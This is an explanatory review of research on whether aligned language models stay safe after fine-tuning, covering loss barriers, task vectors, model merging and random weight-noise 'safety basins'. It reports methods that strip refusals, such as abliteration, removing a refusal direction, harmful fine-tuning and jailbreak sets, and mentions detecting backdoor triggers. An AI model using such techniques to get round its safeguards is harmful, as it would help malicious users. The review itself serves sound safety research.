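They conjectured that two models are mechanistically dissimilar if they are separated by a barrier that can't be removed by reordering neurons or using some other symmetry. They showed that this holds for a simplified network with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, they relied on experiments with a planted shortcut.

Researchers trained image classifiers on pictures, some of which had a small box whose position gave away the right answer. They then fine-tuned the classifiers on pictures without boxes. At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network generally stayed linearly connected to the original and still used the box's position whenever there was a box. At a large learning rate, a loss barrier appeared between the two networks, and the fine-tuned network stopped using the box.

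The table gives accuracies for networks whose original training set had boxes in 60% of its pictures. Each was fine-tuned on 2,500 clean pictures.

| Fine-tuning | No box | Box in a random place | Different picture, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 75.8% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Designed to create a barrier | 74.1% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

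All three networks do about equally well on clean pictures. But after ordinary fine-tuning, a misplaced box leads the network to the wrong answer, and a correctly placed one produces the answer that matches the box even when the picture shows something else. Lubana and colleagues' method, in the last row, trains the network to be separated from the original by a barrier and to represent pictures with and without boxes in similar ways. Both parts mattered, so the experiment doesn't show that crossing a barrier is enough to remove an unwanted behavior.

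This is worrying for anyone who hopes fine-tuning will fix a flawed base model. Refusals appear to be less durable than these shortcuts, so a base model's good habits may not last as well. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning OLMo-2-13B on Alpaca or Dolly, two ordinary instruction datasets, weakened its refusals in every run.

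### Is fine-tuning path-dependent?

Training is *path-dependent* if chance details, such as the order of the examples, change how the finished model behaves. If fine-tuning is path-dependent, we learn less about one descendant's behavior by testing another, even when both were trained on the same data.

The BERT results inspired an argument that fine-tuning a large language model with different seeds should often produce models that generalise differently. Fine-tuned copies of BERT fall into separate basins and follow different rules, while copies of RoBERTa and T5, which were pretrained for longer, mostly stay connected or at least don't form clear clusters. Separate basins may therefore be a sign of unfinished pretraining. Developers usually stop pretraining a large model well before its loss stops falling, because the computing power is better used on a bigger model, so large models should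 resemble BERT.

Later measurements don't support the inference that unfinished pretraining leads to separate basins. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) duplicated a model, changed one copy's weights slightly, and fine-tuned both copies on the same data in the same order. They then measured the loss barrier between the results. They tested a reproduction of BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining, and the last checkpoint gave the *largest* barriers on two of the five tasks. That model had gone through its pretraining data about 100 times, so it is a poor stand-in for a large model that is trained on most of its data only once.

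Kwok and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on mathematics problems. Longer pretraining could again make the outcome less stable. The final checkpoint had seen 3 trillion tokens, about 3,000 per weight. If the argument is right, a small model with that much pretraining should be among the most stable. Each result is an average of only two runs, but the results are enough to show that more pretraining doesn't always help.

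#### How much the seed changes safety

The argument's conclusion could still be true for other reasons, so it is better to look at behaviour directly. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) found that changing the random seed used in fine-tuning significantly changed language models' overall scores on standard language tests, as well as their answers to individual questions. There is less evidence about safety. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely compare several seeds, because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

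*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes one such comparison, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-weight Llama fine-tuned on Dolly, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially in every case, so the seed affected only the size of the increase.

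The OLMo-2-13B results look much the same. Mathematics problems and the ordinary instructions weakened its refusals with all three seeds, and medical questions weakened them with none. Only the effect of coding tasks varied by seed, with weaker refusals for one of the three. The choice of data mattered more than the seed, except in this borderline case.

Changing the learning schedule doesn't seem to help either. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports using alternative schedules to try to steer one harmful fine-tuning run into a different local minimum. None of the schedules produced a clearly better-aligned model that had learned the training data equally well.

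#### The seed of the pretraining run

Random variation in pretraining may matter more than random variation in fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers, identical except for their seeds, on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each model to work out angles between lines that join cities. Each fine-tuning question used cities only from the Americas or only from elsewhere, while the test questions mixed the two groups.

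The models' final pretraining losses were within a 5% band, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised best, about as many as chance would give. Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the bases with 14 seeds each, and the seed made little difference except for bases on the border between good and bad generalisation.

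They then tried to repair a bad base by training it to imitate a good one. Accuracy on the mixed questions stayed at 7% when they trained it to match the good model's next-token predictions, but rose to 28% when they trained it to match the good model's internal activations. Two bases can therefore give nearly the same answers now and still respond very differently to the same fine-tuning. The models were tiny and the task had nothing to do with safety, but the result is a problem for any forecast that relies only on the base's loss or current answers.

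This evidence supports a weaker version of the path-dependence argument. Seeds change the behaviour of fine-tuned models, sometimes enough to matter, but the models needn't be in separate basins for this to happen. Kwok and colleagues found that even networks with no barrier between them had somewhat different internal activations, probably because connected networks can still give different outputs for individual examples.

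### Why a missing barrier proves so little

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that a barrier between two models implies that they have different mechanisms. It follows that models with the same mechanisms have no barrier between them, once we allow for symmetries. Models without a barrier between them could still have different mechanisms. An earlier workshop abstract by Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, *A Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity*, made the stronger claim that such models have the same mechanisms, but the full paper allows exceptions and gives one.

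Two linear models can be in the same basin and still behave differently on inputs unlike their training data. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in all the training data x₁ and x₂ both equal the right answer. Any weights that add up to 1 then give perfect predictions, so the training loss is zero at (1, 0), at (0, 1), and all along the line between them. But on an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 0.

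Lubana and colleagues regard such cases as mainly theoretical for deep networks. They may be right when the loss measures the behaviour in question, as it did with their boxes. But the linear example describes the problem well when language loss is used to predict refusals. Ordinary text is like the data in which x₁ and x₂ agree, and a harmful request is like the input on which the two models give different outputs.

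Measuring the barrier in refusal loss instead wouldn't help the developer much. Each model's refusal loss already shows how well it handles the test requests, regardless of the loss on the line between the models. And even if the loss stayed flat along that line, this wouldn't show how the models handle jailbreaks that the test left out.

A barrier is more useful as a warning than its absence is as reassurance. If a barrier in language loss separates a descendant from its base, and no reordering of neurons removes it, the descendant may well work differently inside, so the base's test results are weaker evidence about it. Without a barrier, the descendant may refuse everything its base refused, or it may refuse nothing.

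## Can safety be read from task vectors?

A task vector records how much training changed every weight, so it may contain information about safety that a loss barrier omits by reducing the difference between two models to one number.

The most ambitious hope is to forecast safety by addition. Call the pretrained base's weights θ₀. Alignment training adds a *safety vector*, s, and later fine-tuning adds a task vector, τ. The descendant's weights are then

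θ₀ + s + τ.

The weights add up by definition. If behaviour added up in the same way, a developer could measure each vector's effect once and calculate the safety of every combination. Ten ways of aligning a base model and a thousand fine-tuning jobs make 10,000 possible descendants, but the developer would have to test only 1,010 vectors.

Let R(θ) be a score for how firmly a model refuses harmful requests. The additive forecast starts from the base's score and adds the change that each vector makes on its own. Its error is the *interaction*,

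I = R(θ₀ + s + τ) − R(θ₀ + s) − R(θ₀ + τ) + R(θ₀),

and the forecast is exactly right when I is zero.

### An example with and without an interaction

Take a model with two weights, x and y, and let s be (1, 0) and τ be (0, 1). The model refuses if its score is above zero and complies if it is below. The table compares two possible formulas for the score.

| Model | R = 3x − y | R = 3x − y − 3xy |
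|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Base + safety (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Base + task (0, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| Base + both (1, 1) | 2 | −1 |

The additive forecast for the last row is 3 − 1 = 2 under either formula. This is correct under the first formula, but under the second the true score is −1, so the fine-tuned model complies with harmful requests. Testing the two vectors separately does not reveal this failure, because the first three rows are the same under both formulas.

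The angle between the vectors does not distinguish the two cases either, since the vectors are perpendicular in both. For short vectors, the interaction is roughly sᵀHτ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of R. This measures how much a step along s changes the effect of a step along τ. Perpendicular vectors satisfy sᵀτ = 0, which does not guarantee that sᵀHτ is zero.

### Adding and subtracting skills

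Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, showed that sums of task vectors often work well for ordinary skills. They fine-tuned CLIP, an image model, separately on eight tasks, such as recognising traffic signs and classifying satellite pictures. When they added two of the task vectors to the original model, the result kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two separately fine-tuned models. The best model with all eight vectors kept 91.2%.

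*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* also subtracts a task vector to remove a behaviour. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size left both figures at the original model's levels, so the effect depended on the vector's direction.

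These experiments show that some sums of task vectors are useful, but not that anyone can predict how a given sum will behave. Ilharco and colleagues multiplied the vectors by a scaling factor, which they chose by testing the combined models on held-out examples. Results also vary between models. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) repeated ordinary task addition on six image and text models, and the sums kept between 77% and 91% of the specialists' accuracy.

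One explanation for why addition works at all comes from Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*. They looked at a model's *features*, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. For two models fine-tuned from one checkpoint on different tasks, they found that mixing the weights gives nearly the same features as mixing the features directly:

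f(αθ₁ + (1−α)θ₂) ≈ αf(θ₁) + (1−α)f(θ₂).

This held at the layers they examined in small image classifiers, even where the loss did not stay flat between the two models. They then derived a rule for adding task vectors and checked it on larger image models and on T5, a text model:

f(θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂)) ≈ ½f(θ₀ + 2λτ₁) + ½f(θ₀ + 2λτ₂).

The rule predicts the combined model's features from those of two simpler models, but each of those must move twice as far along its task vector. The general theorem for k vectors multiplies each one by k + 1, so predicting the features for eight vectors requires models that have moved nine times as far in each direction. The theorem also assumes that the property carries over from one pair of models to the next, which is conjectured but not proved.

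More pretraining improved the approximation, which is encouraging for large language models. But Zhou and colleagues didn't test refusals, which could change abruptly when weights are mixed, as explicit reasoning did in the Qwen3 mixtures.

### Adding safety back to fine-tuned models

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that use merging to restore safety weakened by fine-tuning. A recent method, *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026), comes close to testing the sum of base, safety vector and task vector. It takes an aligned model and a copy with weakened refusals, and trains a LoRA correction that makes the copy handle harmful requests as the original does. It keeps the correction only in the layers that respond most strongly to harmful prompts compared with ordinary ones.

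This produces a safety adapter that they can add to other fine-tuned models of the same family. For each new model, they adjust only one multiplier per layer, using a few examples. They tried it on five models, each fine-tuned on four ordinary classification and reasoning tasks. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the tasks and three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With the adapter |
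|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | 32.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | 11.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | 35.8% |
| Average | 32.2% | 39.9% | 28.4% |

Accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks stayed at about 90%. The adapter helped, but its effect ranged from 4 percentage points for Llama to 22 for the small Qwen model, so one family's result wouldn't have predicted another's.

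We can check additivity more directly within a family. On one set of harmful requests, the four fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B had attack success rates between 43.4% and 56.4%. Wang and colleagues added the same adapter to all four with every multiplier fixed at 1, and the rates fell to between 35.3% and 36.5%. If the effects had simply added, the spread would have stayed at 13 points, but it shrank to about 1 point. The results were still predictable in one sense, because a developer who tested one of these models with the adapter could have forecast the rates for the other three well.

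On Llama-3-8B, by contrast, the adapter with adjusted multipliers barely lowered the rates on the same requests, and the spread between the four tasks shrank only from 14 points to 13. We don't know why the two families differ.

The rates also depend heavily on the judge. The main judge labeled about 43% of the answers from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models harmful. A second judge, given a sample of 2,400 answers, labeled 80 harmful, or 3%, and 11 with the adapter. The adapter helps under both judges, but a forecast of "30% attack success" means little without the name of the judge.

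### Merging safe and unsafe models

People also combine models without checking whether each one is safe. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, made 120 merges from three aligned models. They merged each model with either a mathematics task vector or one from an "abliterated" copy, whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. They used four merging methods at five strengths, and counted an answer as harmful only if two judges agreed.

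Qwen2.5-7B answered 20% of 400 harmful requests before merging, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 17%. Adding more of the refusal-removing vector steadily raised these rates, to 61% and 54%. The four merging methods gave nearly the same results, so the vector's direction and strength mattered much more than the choice of method.

The mathematics vector had different effects on different models. It appeared to make Qwen and Llama slightly safer, though Ma and colleagues attribute most of this to how the judges scored copyright requests. Mistral-7B started at 48%, and merging in either vector raised that to between 51% and 65%. Predicting how a mathematics vector will affect safety therefore requires considering the model that receives it.

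Testing that model on plain requests may not be enough either. On a subset of 50 requests, an automated search for jailbreaks raised Qwen's attack success rate from 24% to 48%, but Llama's only from 20% to 22%. After a mathematics merge, Gemma-2-9B answered 2% of plain harmful requests, but 60% when Ma and colleagues used a set of known jailbreaks. The unmerged Gemma had already answered 64% with the jailbreaks, so the weakness came from the starting model, and a developer who had tested that model with jailbreaks could have predicted it.

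Hu and colleagues merged instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B with their pretrained bases in varying proportions. Scores for avoiding toxic text fell towards the base's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed nearly flat. Hu and colleagues call the base a "Safety Floor" and argue that any merge of an aligned model with its own base is at least as safe as the base.

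Their measurements fit this description, but the argument relies mainly on the base already being public, which doesn't limit how the merge behaves. A merge that has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse could help a malicious user more than a base that only continues text. The claim also covers only models on the line between the base and its instruct version, which leaves out nearly all descendants.

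### Directions that preserve safety

Another approach is to look for safe or dangerous directions in weight space and judge a task vector by its direction. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with the *alignment direction*, which runs from the pretrained base to the aligned checkpoint. It compares this with harmful directions, found by fine-tuning the aligned model on harmful examples.

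They measured how far a model could move in each direction before it became unsafe. The safe range along the alignment direction was 13 times as long as the range along a harmful direction for Llama 2, 44 times for Qwen2 and 67 times for Gemma 2. They call this region a "narrow safety basin", in contrast to the broad one that Peng and colleagues found with random directions. The safe range is limited even along the alignment direction, because a large enough step backwards leads to the unaligned base.

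Yang and colleagues infer that changes perpendicular to the alignment direction are the dangerous ones, but the results show only that a few special directions are dangerous. The harmful directions were almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006, but so were the random directions in the same comparison, with a cosine of 0.0085. In both cases, more than 99.99% of the vector's squared length is perpendicular to the alignment direction, and almost any direction in such a large space would be similar. Since random changes of moderate size leave refusals intact, being perpendicular to the alignment direction can't be what makes a change harmful.

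Their defence, AsFT, adds a penalty during fine-tuning:

total loss = task loss + λ‖τ⊥‖²,

where τ⊥ is the part of the change that lies across the alignment direction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2's chat model on 1,000 examples of sorting news stories by topic, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of harmful requests, and AsFT lowered this to 4.0% with the same accuracy on news. When a fifth of the data was harmful, the rate fell from 46.8% to 6.0%. Averaged over four chat models, it fell from 43.1% to 7.6%.

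These are large improvements, but they don't establish that the alignment direction is special. Taken literally, it is one line in a space of billions of dimensions, so penalising all movement perpendicular to it is nearly the same as penalising all movement. A model that stays close to its starting weights will usually keep its refusals. Yang and colleagues also tried penalising movement *along* the alignment direction, which didn't help, but harmful updates hardly move the weights that way. A better control would use the same penalty with a random direction in place of the alignment direction.

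One variant of AsFT does suggest that direction matters. It is meant for cases where the pretrained base isn't available, and it steers fine-tuning away from a harmful direction found from examples. Across five training set sizes, this lowered the average rate of unsafe answers from 14.8% to 9.0%, compared with 3.2% for standard AsFT.

### The search for a safety subspace

If safety had its own directions, a developer could remove the harmful part of a task vector and keep the rest. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights.

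They built two candidate *subspaces*, each a set of directions and all their combinations. One came from the difference between the aligned model and its base, and the other from the difference between the base and a version they had fine-tuned only on safe answers. For both, they used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix of weight changes into perpendicular directions ranked by size. They kept the largest directions.

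They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers. In both cases, the candidate subspaces contained no more of the change from training than random subspaces of the same size. The part of the change inside the candidate subspaces affected behaviour unusually strongly, but it increased mathematical skill as well as harmfulness.

The same thing happened when they trained on a mixture of the two, with 20% harmful data. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the full update raised mathematics accuracy from 47% to 60% and harmfulness from 1.55 to 2.16 on a five-point scale. Keeping only the part in the top half of the alignment directions gave 55% accuracy and a harmfulness score of 1.80, while a random half gave 52% and 1.68. No choice of subspace kept the gain in mathematics without also increasing harmfulness.

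A safety subspace might still lie elsewhere, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates' main directions with each other. Alignment and harmful fine-tuning have opposite effects on refusals, so they should overlap strongly if both work through one set of safety directions. But harmful training overlapped most with mathematics training. In models trained only on safe answers, the largest overlap was between safety and mathematics.

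Finally, they looked for separate regions in the models' internal activations, but the activations from two sets of harmful prompts didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with those from mathematics prompts. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning, and that no linear subspace isolates it.

The tests do not fully support the conclusion. Two groups of activations can span the same subspace and still be easy to tell apart. For example, the points (1, x) and (−1, x), with x taking many values, both span the whole plane, but a vertical line separates them. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) separated harmful prompts from harmless ones in a chat model by measuring activations along a single direction. The weight tests concentrate on the largest directions in each update, so they could also miss a small direction with a strong effect on refusals.

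### Do the two studies conflict?

AsFT and the subspace study conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that harmful fine-tuning doesn't move a model mainly along the alignment direction, which is the change that alignment made to the model. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that harm lies in directions perpendicular to the alignment direction, while Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment direction has no special connection with safety. The geometry alone isn't enough to show which view is right, because mathematics training also moves a model almost entirely perpendicular to the alignment direction.

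Ponkshe and colleagues trained the model first and then removed part of the change, whereas AsFT applies its penalty during training, so the model can learn the task another way. This difference may explain why they seem to disagree about whether restricting an update can remove harm without removing skill. On mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, AsFT reduced unsafe answers from 56.0% to 14.4%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 23.8% to 26.0%. A defence like this can work even if safety has no subspace of its own.

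Ma and colleagues' results directly challenge Ponkshe and colleagues' conclusion. They found a refusal direction in each layer by comparing Qwen2.5-7B with its abliterated copy. Removing that one direction per layer raised attack success from 20% to 64%, while mathematics accuracy fell only from 80% to 79% and general knowledge from 74% to 73%. So refusals can be separated from abilities at least well enough to remove them on their own.

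### Reading an unfamiliar task vector

If every dangerous task vector pointed along this refusal direction, a developer could screen descendants by comparing their weights, without prompting them. Ma and colleagues tried this by calculating the share of each vector's squared length that lay in a small subspace around the refusal direction. The share was 0.99 for the abliterated model's vector and about 0.001 for vectors from fine-tuning on mathematics, code, medicine, finance or law.

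The first figure is high partly by construction, because the subspace was found using that same abliterated model. A better test was a model whose maker had removed its refusals by ordinary fine-tuning. It answered 63% of harmful requests, but its share was 0.001, the same as for a harmless mathematics vector. Merging it into Qwen raised attack success from 20% to 47%. A vector from ordinary instruction data had a larger share, 0.034, but raised the rate to only 28%. There are evidently many ways to remove refusals, and most don't involve the one direction that is easy to find.

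Other parts of a task vector are more readable. Zhong and Raghunathan found that its largest directions often correspond to newly learned behaviours. By monitoring a model's activations along these directions, they caught 93% to 100% of the prompts that used a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that switches off refusals, and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. For topics a model had been trained to forget, detection ranged from 36% to 95%. The method can show that training added something unusual, but it needs the descendant's own weights and actual prompts. It also doesn't estimate how often the model will comply with harmful requests.

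Ma and colleagues used the geometry of the task vectors to predict how much each merge would raise the success rate of jailbreak attacks, and tested the predictions on a base model left out of the fit. The predictions were no better than chance, but with only three base models and two kinds of vector, the test could have detected only a very strong relationship.

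## Random changes to the weights of an aligned model

Anyone with a model's weights can test how easily its refusals break without fine-tuning it. They can shift the weights in random directions, send harmful requests to the altered model, and see how far the weights can move before it complies. If models that keep refusing after larger random changes also keep refusing after more fine-tuning, this test would help a developer predict the safety of fine-tuned versions from the starting model alone.

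### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues ran this experiment on chat models in 2024. They first drew a random number from a bell curve for every weight, which gives a random direction in weight space. They then rescaled the direction layer by layer, so that its part in each layer was as long as that layer's own weights:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) × ‖θᵢ‖

Here dᵢ is the part of the random direction for layer i, θᵢ is that layer's weights, and ‖·‖ means length. Without this step, the same noise might ruin a layer with small weights and hardly affect one with large weights. The altered model has weights θ + αd̂, so at α = 0.1 each layer's weights have moved by 10% of their length.

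They varied α from −0.5 to 0.5 in 20 steps. At each step they searched the model's answers to 80 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection for refusal phrases, as they did between Llama 2 and its chat version. They turned off random sampling, so any change in behaviour came from the weights.

The attack success rate hardly changed close to the original model, then rose almost in a single step further out. Peng and colleagues found this safety basin in Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct and Vicuna-7B. They also found it with a different set of harmful requests, and when they used Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, to classify the answers. The 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model had a wider basin than the 7-billion-weight version.

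In Wang's measurements, instruction training moved two models of about this size by less than 5% of the length of their weight vectors, so the random changes in this experiment are at least ten times as large. If only distance mattered, ordinary fine-tuning would almost never break a model's refusals.

Along one random direction, Llama 2 at α = −0.25 solved a simple arithmetic problem and also offered guidelines for creating computer viruses. At α = 0.25, it refused the virus request but failed the arithmetic. The model can therefore lose its refusals while still writing fluently. Perplexity stayed low until α passed about 0.4 in either direction. At both ends of the range the model wrote gibberish, which the search counts as compliance, so the results there are misleading.

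### VISAGE as a forecast

Peng and colleagues summarise the landscape in a score called VISAGE, the average safety margin over random moves:

VISAGE = average of [100 − ASR(α)], for α drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, where ASR(α) < 100

ASR is the attack success rate in per cent. The score is an average over three random directions, because using as many as eight changed it little.

Read literally, the condition at the end of the formula leaves out every point where the model complies with all requests, so the score measures how deep the basin is but not how wide. Suppose one model refuses everything up to α = 0.1 in either direction and another up to α = 0.4, and both comply with everything beyond that. Both score 100, but they would score 20 and 80 if the average included all points. Peng and colleagues do call VISAGE an average depth, and they leave a measure of width to future work. But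 forecasting how far someone can safely fine-tune a model would require the width.

They tested the forecast by fine-tuning two of the four models on harmful examples, changing all the weights.

| | Llama-2-7B-chat | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| VISAGE | 85.32 | 73.26 |
| Attack success before fine-tuning (520 requests) | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| After 10 harmful examples (80 requests) | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| After 10 harmful examples (520 requests) | 85.2% | 89.2% |
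| After 100 harmful examples (80 requests) | 100% | 100% |
| After 100 harmful examples (520 requests) | 95.4% | 96.7% |

Llama 2 had the higher score and stayed slightly safer, as predicted. But a random guess has an even chance of ranking two models correctly, and the attack success rates before fine-tuning give the same ranking, so the random weight changes added nothing here. After ten harmful examples, the difference between the models was only four requests out of 80. Those ten examples removed almost all of both models' refusals, which would matter much more to a developer than which model scored higher.

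The scores are also inconsistent. Another table in the same paper lists Vicuna at 77.37 with its default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. The models' ranking stays the same, but the discrepancy is a third of the original gap between them. Changing the system prompt can shift a score far more. An earlier version of Mistral-7B-instruct, with the same weights, scored 74.11 with its default prompt and 20.78 with none. Anyone who runs a published model can delete its system prompt, so a score measured with one may overstate how safe the weights are.

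Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones. Attack success was 0.2% for Llama 2, which must mean one request out of 520, and 1.3% for Vicuna. They attribute this to the safe examples keeping the models inside the safety basin, which is true almost by definition, since the basin is the region where refusals survive. A simpler explanation is that the safe examples taught the models to keep refusing. Two fine-tuning runs that started from the same model and used the same harmful examples ended with attack success near 100% in one and near zero in the other, so no score for the starting model alone could have predicted both results.

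#### Later tests on other models

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report a VISAGE score of 78.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 67.7 for Llama-3.1-8B in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned both models on 3,000 randomly chosen examples from the Dolly instruction dataset. Attack success rose to 12.7% for Qwen and 9.8% for Llama, so the model with the higher VISAGE score was less safe after fine-tuning.

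The ranking reversed when Bach and colleagues trained the models on four tasks in turn: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, attack success was 36.7% for Qwen and 44.2% for Llama, with standard deviations of 14 and 23 points, so the difference may be noise. They also set the range of α separately for each model, which makes the two scores hard to compare.

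*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) also uses VISAGE to measure how robust a model is after fine-tuning. It tested Qwen2.5-7B after ordinary LoRA training and after three methods meant to protect safety. The model scored 21.1 after LoRA and 56.1 after the best of the three methods. Such scores may help developers choose between defences, but computing them requires the finished model, which a developer could test directly on harmful requests.

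With two small comparisons that partly disagree, nobody yet knows whether VISAGE predicts anything that the starting attack success rate doesn't.

### Do other abilities have basins too?

Peng and colleagues thought that the basin was specific to safety. They tested Llama 2 on three subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, as they moved its weights along one random direction. The scores changed gradually and differently for each subject. In algebra, the model at α = 0.2 scored highest, above the original.

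Chen, Wei and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, published at ICLR 2026 with "Exploring" in place of "Unveiling". They tested the instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model, and found basins for general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety, which they measured by refusals. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was about as wide as the general knowledge basin, and the coding basin was narrower. In Mistral, the safety basin was much narrower than the general knowledge basin. Chen and colleagues suggest that Mistral may therefore lose its refusals more easily in fine-tuning, but they didn't test this.

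They attribute the disagreement to the scoring. They had each model write an answer and marked it right or wrong, whereas they say Peng and colleagues scored abilities by likelihood, the probability a model gives to the correct answer. When they switched to a likelihood score, the landscape became smooth.

Suppose noise lowers the probability of a refusal from 0.99 to 0.6. A model that always picks the most likely answer still refuses, so its right-or-wrong score doesn't change, but the loss on the refusal rises from 0.01 to 0.51. When the probability of refusal falls below that of a harmful answer, the model complies. A steady decline in the probability of refusal can therefore appear as a flat score followed by a sudden drop. A basin measured with this score shows how much noise it takes to change the answers, but it may not show that a model is already close to that point.

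Chen and colleagues accept that picking the most likely word contributes to the shape, but they don't think it fully explains it. They asked Qwen for a plan to hack a government database, then made the same request to nine copies with randomly altered weights. All nine refused, though their wording varied and one offered advice on protecting data instead. The noise was evidently strong enough to change which words the model chose without changing whether it refused.

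#### How flat the basins are

Chen and colleagues say that scores inside a basin are literally unchanged. For refusals, mathematics and general knowledge, they did stay the same over a short distance in Qwen2.5-7B. The coding scores look more like a slope:

| Typical change per weight | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 88% | 89% | 86% | 80% | 74% | 45% | 0% |

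A flat average can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Gan and Isola found that random changes to a large pretrained model sometimes make it better at a task. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on 18 models, with 300 random changes at each of several strengths, and kept the 20 that did best on some mathematics problems. In 12 of the models, some of these still beat the original on new problems, though on average only a fifth of the 20 did. The improvement may have little to do with the weights. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues added random numbers to the model's output scores instead of changing its weights. This worked at least as well on most reasoning tasks, and they attribute the gains to having many varied answers to choose from.

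The safety basin doesn't have a sharp edge in every experiment either. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added noise to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used three methods to score its answers to requests from HarmBench, another collection of harmful prompts.

| Noise level | Perplexity | Attack success: HarmBench's own judge | Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
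| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 1 | 10.4 | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.5 | 13.9 | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| 2 | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |

Attack success rises gradually by all three measures, starting at the lowest noise level. The choice of requests may account for part of the difference. Llama 3 refuses almost everything in AdvBench, so a moderate amount of noise may not change any of its decisions. It already answers more than a tenth of the HarmBench requests, and it is probably close to answering others, which it starts to answer one by one as the noise grows. The measured increase also depends on the judge. At the highest noise level, it is 15 points by the refusal-phrase search but only 6 by HarmBench's own judge. Perplexity has more than doubled by then, so some of the answers without a refusal phrase may just be bad writing.

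#### Model size and training

Basins grow with model size. Chen and colleagues compared six Qwen2.5 models and found no real basin at half a billion weights, a clear one at 7 billion, and one nearly twice as wide at 32 billion. This agrees with what Peng and colleagues saw in Llama 2. But Chen and colleagues added the same amount of noise to every weight, without scaling it to each layer, so models whose weights are larger in magnitude may seem more resistant to noise than they are.

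Chen and colleagues observed that the basin of a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights also widened during pretraining. They suggest that the randomness in ordinary training moves a model towards flatter regions. Training a model for longer might therefore make it more tolerant of noise even after its loss has almost stopped falling. However, a small GPT-2 does not refuse requests, so the observation concerns only its language loss.

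### Worst-case and fine-tuning directions

Chen and colleagues also searched for the worst direction in which to change an aligned model's weights. They repeatedly adjusted a direction to raise the loss as much as possible, while keeping it as long as a random direction. Along the resulting direction, every ability they measured in all three models collapsed at the shortest distance they tested, so a plot of this landscape shows no basin.

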